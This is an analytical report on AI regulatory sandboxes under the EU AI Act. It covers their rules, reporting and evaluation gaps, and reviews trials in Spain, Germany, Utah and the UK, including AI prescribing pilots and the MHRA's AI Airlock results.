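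Recruitment is not one of the five areas. A public employment service might argue that its system improves public services, but a start-up selling to private employers could hardly do so. To use the employer's old applications, the start-up needs a legal basis under ordinary data protection law, as it would outside the sandbox. The EDPS worried that firms and authorities might overlook this requirement and asked the Commission to state it explicitly in the implementing regulation.

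Article 4a, which the 2026 amendments added, does allow the start-up to process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Its conditions are similar to those of Article 59, but it applies whether or not the firm is in a sandbox.

The EDPS also noted that an authority can stop a test because of a risk to fundamental rights, but that the Act's article on cooperation with the bodies that protect those rights gives no explicit guidance on consulting them. It recommended that the implementing regulation clarify the need to consult these bodies. The amendments of July 2026 partly address this concern by requiring the Commission to lay down detailed rules on the data protection authority's role in sandboxes. The Act already required sandboxes to involve that authority where a system processes personal data.

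### What reaches legislators

Each national authority must report on its sandbox to the AI Office and to the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The first report is due a year after the sandbox opens, with another every year until it closes. The reports must cover results, incidents and lessons learned and, where relevant, recommend changes to the Act. The authority must publish each report or an abstract of it, and the Commission takes the reports into account "where appropriate". Lessons from the sandboxes therefore reach the people who could revise the law, although nobody has to act on them.

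Exit reports contain more detail but are harder to obtain. The Commission and the Board may read one only if the participant agrees, and publication needs the explicit agreement of both the participant and the authority. A start-up whose system turned out to discriminate would have a strong reason to refuse. The published exit reports may therefore give too favourable a picture, as medical journals do when failed drug trials go unpublished. The annual reports should partly correct this, because authorities must include incidents in them. The Commission's draft also has two overlapping provisions on publishing exit reports or their key findings, and the EDPS asked whether one is meant for cases where the participant objects.

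Articles 57 to 59 do not require authorities to use a comparison group, record how firms or the public were faring before a test, or measure the same outcomes in every country. Article 58 does call for tools to measure aspects of a product's performance, such as accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but these tools do not measure the effects of a rule.

An authority could still build a comparison into the sandbox plan, which would provide good evidence about the product. In the recruitment test, it could have the employer's recruiters rank the same applications without seeing the system's output, then compare the two rankings for errors and bias.

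Measuring the sandbox's effect on firms would be harder. Article 58 gives authorities little room to reject eligible applicants by lottery, because sandboxes must be open to any provider that meets the criteria and must keep up with demand. An authority with too few places could perhaps draw lots to decide which firms start first, and compare them with those still waiting.

Authorities will also learn less if every sandbox covers a single sector. The EDPS argues that such a sandbox may show how a risk appears in that sector but not what causes it. Large language models can produce false or biased answers in both banks and hospitals, so the EDPS suggests organising some sandboxes around a technology.

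### Late sandboxes and uneven ones

Member states originally had until 2 August 2026 to open a sandbox. The amendments gave them until 2 August 2027, four months before the high-risk requirements begin to apply to recruitment systems. If our start-up applied to a sandbox that opened on the last permitted day, it could wait until early November for an answer. It would then have a month to run its test and fix any problems before the requirements applied.

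Most governments had made little visible progress on their sandboxes by August 2025. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports a count made that month by the law professor Deirdre Ahern. Only Spain had a working sandbox, five countries were setting one up, four had said they intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. These figures add up to 26 of the 27 member states. The count is now well over a year old, but Marcelin was still relying on it in April 2026.

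The implementing regulation that sets common rules for the sandboxes is also late. The Commission published a draft in December 2025 but had not adopted it by April 2026, so governments had to design their sandboxes and train staff without the final rules. In July the amendments required the regulation to cover governance and the role of data protection authorities as well.

Marcelin also warns of fragmentation. Some authorities will have more money and expertise than others, and firms may choose the least demanding sandbox. Mutual recognition makes this more tempting. Participation must have the same legal effects throughout the EU, so an exit report from a lax authority would also count in countries with stricter authorities.

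A firm's potential gain from this is limited because even a lenient authority can't waive the Act's requirements. The authority can offer undemanding guidance, protection from fines if the firm follows that guidance, and a flattering exit report. Authorities elsewhere must give the report some weight but keep their own powers, and people harmed by the system can still sue.

Common rules on selection, sandbox plans and exit reports should narrow the differences further. But Article 58 also requires the Commission to leave national authorities as much flexibility as possible, so some differences will remain. Common rules do even less about unequal budgets. Governments must provide sufficient resources, but the Act doesn't specify an amount. Sharing sandboxes may be a more practical remedy, since the Act lets countries run one jointly or join an existing one that gives their firms equivalent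 coverage.

The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office to set up its own sandbox at EU level. It would be for systems that the Office supervises directly, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model. Our start-up would stay with its national authority if it had built its system on another company's model. Small and medium-sized firms would have priority, although many companies that develop both a general-purpose model and the products based on it are large.

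### The Council's recommendation

On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed on a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general. According to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026), the Council of the EU, which represents their governments, noted that a sandbox can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. Such exemptions are closer to experimental legislation than anything in Articles 57 to 59 of the AI Act.

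However, the recommendation does not give our start-up a waiver from the AI Act. It is not binding, and Europalov reports that the Commission proposed it for areas that EU legislation on sandboxes does not yet cover. National authorities can't waive EU law on their own, so the exemptions could matter more for an AI product held back by a national rule, such as a delivery robot in a country whose traffic law bans driverless vehicles from the pavement.

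In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) commented on the proposal in October, calling it "a quiet attempt at bottom-up regulatory simplification" and not only administrative coordination. If several countries exempted firms from similar rules and nothing went wrong, governments would have a reason to ask whether they needed those rules. They could conclude much more safely that the rules were unnecessary if they had also followed similar firms that were still subject to them.

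The recommendation addresses some of the problems with the AI Act's sandboxes. Under it, governments should settle participants' liability in advance, which would at least let firms price the risk or insure against it. For tests in several countries, the authorities should agree on how to share responsibility. The recommendation also encourages member states and the Commission to write joint guidance on evaluating sandboxes. This guidance could call for comparison groups, which the AI Act does not require.

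## What have trials with AI systems shown so far?

Spain, Germany, Utah and the UK have run trials with AI. Only Utah's programme is based on exempting firms from a law. The other three tested products, or the sandbox procedure itself, without changing the rules.

### Spain

In November 2023, Spain's government issued a decree, *Real Decreto 817/2023, de 8 de noviembre* (BOE, 2023), to find out whether companies could meet the requirements the EU was planning for high-risk systems. Because the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, the decree used the Council's 2022 draft as its reference. The decree could last no more than 36 months, and the first firms began work only in April 2025, 17 months in, when the Act was already final.

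Spain's AI sandbox received 44 applications according to the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), but 41 according to an introductory guide by AESIA (2025), the country's AI supervision agency. Officials chose twelve systems in six sectors: essential services, biometrics, employment, critical infrastructure, machinery and healthcare products. They scored applicants on criteria including innovation, social impact and explainability, and looked for a mix of company sizes. They could admit only systems that would be ready for the market by the end of the sandbox.

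The decree offered participants no legal relief. They had to obey data protection law and any rules specific to their sector, and they were liable for damage they caused through a breach or negligence. Passing the assessment had no legal effect outside the sandbox.

In three phases, firms received training and advice on their obligations, then analysed and adapted their systems, and finally checked whether they complied. Under the decree, each firm assessed its own system and defended the result before officials, who could give it three months to fix any shortcomings. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), these simulated assessments covered both paperwork, such as risk management and data traceability, and technical performance, including robustness, error rates and demographic bias.

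Neither AESIA's announcement nor the ministry's gives figures on these measures for any system, so readers can't tell from them how many of the twelve were biased, or whether complying with the requirements made them less biased. The ministry closed the sandbox on 12 June 2026, when eleven systems had finished, and did not explain what happened to the twelfth.

The trial's main product is a set of 16 guides, which AESIA published in December 2025. Two are introductions, thirteen cover technical requirements such as human oversight and cybersecurity, and the last is a checklist tool. The guides are not binding, but a small firm may find them very helpful while most of the EU's technical standards are still missing. It is hard to tell how much the trial shaped them, because officials had written the first versions before any firm joined and then revised them with the participants. The decree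 let the ministry keep drafts confidential, so outsiders may not be able to trace what changed.

The decree also requires the ministry to publish a report with its conclusions and recommendations, which would naturally cover any requirements that were unclear or too expensive to meet. The closing announcement mentions the guides but no such report.

Neither the ministry nor AESIA names any requirement that changed because of the sandbox. Spain could not have amended the AI Act by itself, though the decree allowed it to pass the sandbox's results to the European Commission and to standards bodies. In May 2026 the government approved an AI bill, and parliament published the full text in June, according to ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026). The bill's sandbox provisions would not change what AI systems must do, but they would allow more sandboxes and require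 authorities that protect fundamental rights to take part in them.

### Germany

The German trial tested the sandbox procedure. For seven months from May 2025, the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse simulated a sandbox under the AI Act. Two medical-device firms took part for about five of those months. The Bundesnetzagentur's final report, *AI Regulatory Sandbox Pilot Project*, appeared in April 2026.

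The authorities gave each firm guidance and an exit report with a roadmap, but they tested no technology because both products were at an early stage and neither firm had test data it could lawfully use. The organisers therefore had no measurements of the products, and drew their lessons from their own regular discussions and from talks with experts and people running other German sandboxes.

The organisers' most practical recommendation is to admit a firm only if it has a specific legal question that matters to other firms too and that a lawyer could not simply answer. They also think that authorities that want to learn about the rules may need to admit some larger, experienced companies, even though the AI Act gives priority to small ones.

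They want applicants' products to be developed enough to have technical documentation and testable software, but unfinished enough to change. An authority should check that suitable data exist before it admits an applicant. It could also offer different services at different stages, such as a legal feasibility study early on and a technical check just before launch. Spain instead turned away immature systems, but a firm that is nearly ready to sell has less freedom to redesign its product.

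The central legal issue in both cases was the overlap between the AI Act, the EU's medical device rules and data protection law, which supports involving several regulators. The organisers do not describe any conflict between these laws in enough detail for a legislator to fix it.

The trials also left some hard questions open. One is whether an authority that learns something from one firm's confidential data can use that knowledge when it advises a competitor. Another is how a lesson should reach the people who write the law. In Germany, the authorities that supervise products often belong to a lower level of government than the legislature that would have to act.

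The trial was a rehearsal, so it changed no rules. The organisers conclude that sandboxes are effective if authorities choose suitable cases and run the sandboxes as a structured learning process. The trial cannot establish that, because it involved only two firms and no tests. The failure to find usable data is more useful evidence, because it shows a specific way a sandbox can go wrong.

### Utah

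Utah's AI Policy Act of March 2024 created an Office of AI Policy that can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", each of which temporarily waives particular laws for one company. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours such waivers, describes the best-known case in its post *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026).

Doctronic, a health company, has an AI tool that decides whether to renew a patient's prescription. Utah law normally requires a doctor to prescribe. An agreement with the state exempted Doctronic from enforcement of professional licensing rules for one year and covered 192 low-risk drugs. Patients still had to see a doctor for a first prescription, and privacy and cybersecurity laws continued to apply.

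In a second pilot, an AI system from Nolla Health has issued new prescriptions for acne without a doctor's visit since 5 October 2026, as Becker's Hospital Review reported that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for patients up to the 500th, and then checks a weekly sample.

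This is a sensible way to relax supervision, but the number of cases is too small to rule out rare errors. If the system made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.97^100) that the first 100 cases contained none. With an error rate of about 0.6%, there would be the same chance of seeing no serious mistakes in 500 patients. That rate may be acceptable for acne creams, but not for drugs that can kill. The calculation also assumes that the reviewing physician notices every mistake.

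Utah can use its waivers to test a rule as well as a product. The state could compare patients who renew prescriptions through the AI with similar patients who go through a doctor, and count missed doses, unsuitable renewals and hospital visits in both groups. The result would be direct evidence on whether the law should require a doctor for renewals. The Foundation's post describes no such comparison and gives no outcome data from Doctronic's renewals, and the acne pilot is only two months old.

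The Foundation itself says that waivers for individual firms can favour some companies over others and that each takes a lot of paperwork. It suggests that Utah should eventually give the same relief to any firm whose system meets a performance benchmark. Someone would first have to decide what level of performance is safe enough, and good data from the pilots could help.

The pilots may also lead to more regulation. *Utah is studying AI in the wild today* (Banta, 2026), a Salt Lake Tribune article, reported in September that the Office was studying where the state might need more rules and that lawmakers expected to set some. Utah had already passed H.B. 452, a law on mental-health chatbots, in 2025 after the Office studied the field. That regulatory learning came from a study, not from the prescription pilots, which started later.

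In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies ask the White House's science office for renewable two-year waivers of federal regulations. Supporters say it would get useful products past outdated rules and show Congress which rules to change. Opponents, including the consumer group Public Citizen, say it would expose the public to risks that the waived rules protect against.

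### The UK

The UK's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has published much more about its results. Its sandbox for medical AI, the AI Airlock, began with four case studies in 2024 and 2025, which it covered in the *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). The second phase started in April 2025. According to the *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), 51 companies and other organisations applied, and the MHRA chose seven products. They included a tool that writes up medical consultations, a weight-loss assistant, and systems that look for cancer in tissue samples or photographs of skin.

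Three of the products were tested in more than one environment. The other four were assessed only through simulations, in which experts worked through scenarios at workshops. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Building on the spirit of exploration* explains that virtual tests used old patient records with names removed, or artificial data, while real-world tests took place in clinical settings. Neither kind of test affected patients' care, so the firms probably had little need for relief from legal requirements.

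The consultation tool, TORTUS, is meant to document what doctor and patient say, but a language model can start suggesting diagnoses, which could bring the tool under stricter rules. Without active safeguards, about 39% of real-world notes showed signs of content beyond the tool's stated purpose, compared with 20% with safeguards. Such content is not necessarily wrong or harmful, but 20% is still a lot for a product whose legal status depends on staying within its purpose.

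The TORTUS trial also showed why laboratory tests can mislead. One safeguard, designed to stop users from manipulating the system, worked well in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, because real users were not trying to manipulate it. Another, which removes invented content, worked in both settings. The MHRA's programme report does not explain how the first safeguard's lack of effect fits with the fall from 39% to 20%, though the 20% figure may reflect several safeguards together.

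Other cases exposed gaps in the rules:

- Octopath, which examines tissue for cancer, found 32% more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of these were real. A test that treats the pathologists' count as the truth would mark them as errors.
- The maker of PANProfiler, another tissue-analysis system, compared two versions of its product. The newer one performed better and had the same purpose, but current guidance did not say clearly whether the update needed a fresh assessment.
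- Numan's weight-loss assistant combined features that each seemed harmless. Together, they made workshop participants think of it as a medical device. When participants saw concrete scenarios, they gave much less weight to disclaimers and more to what the product did.

The MHRA also concluded that human review may become a weaker safeguard over time. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in real use, and workshop participants thought that doctors may stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. This is plausible, but the programme report includes no measurement of whether doctors became less careful.

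Another limit of these findings is that they come from firms with an interest in how their products look. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* notes that the agency helped to frame the questions and advised on methods, but the firms ran all the tests and analysed the results themselves. The finding that 39% of notes may have gone beyond their purpose is more believable, because a firm gains little from reporting it.

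The MHRA commissioned Woodnewton, an outside research agency, to evaluate its Airlock sandbox through interviews, observation and surveys. Participants were very satisfied with the programme and the open discussion. Technical experts thought tests needed 6 to 12 months, but firms had about six. The most consistent complaint was that the Airlock had not yet led to clearer guidance or policy. The evaluation covered people's experience of the sandbox but did not show whether it made any device safer.

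The programme report makes 31 recommendations, nearly all to the MHRA, manufacturers or the bodies that certify devices. Several concern "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer agrees in advance which updates it may make without a new assessment. Draft regulations that appeared while the MHRA was preparing the report would give such plans a legal basis for some devices.

This is the closest any of the four trials has come to a change in binding rules, but the timing is weak evidence that the Airlock led to the draft. The MHRA had already published principles for these plans, regulators in other countries were working on them too, and the agency does not credit the Airlock. The Airlock also shared its findings with a national commission on AI in healthcare. In October 2026 the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to the Health Research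 Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The Airlock may have influenced some of them, but their acceptance does not show which.

The MHRA opened applications for a third phase at the same time, focused on monitoring devices after they reach the market. On 23 November, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (MHRA, 2026) announced a separate round for mental health with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the health service. The agencies cite research in which 37% of adults had used an AI chatbot for help with their mental health or wellbeing. Some of these chatbots may count as medical devices while others do not, a problem that also came up with Numan's assistant. The round has just opened for applications and has no results yet.

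### Results by kind

| Trial | Guidance produced | Products tested | Harms measured | Rules changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 16 non-binding guides | 12 systems, of which 11 finished | No figures in the official announcements | None named |
| Germany | Advice for authorities that run sandboxes | None | None | None |
| Utah | None described in the accounts of the pilots | AI that renews prescriptions and AI that prescribes for acne | No figures in the Foundation for American Innovation's account | Temporary waivers only |
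| UK | 31 recommendations, with formal guidance still to come | 7 products, 4 of them only in simulations | Errors and out-of-scope content, but not harm to patients | None credited to the trial |

The last two columns contain no count of people harmed or spared harm, and no lasting requirement that someone rewrote because of what a trial found. These are the results that matter most. The UK's tests produced no data on harm because the UK chose, reasonably, to keep them away from patients' care. In Utah, patients take the drugs that the AI prescribes, so Utah is the best placed of the four to provide both results.
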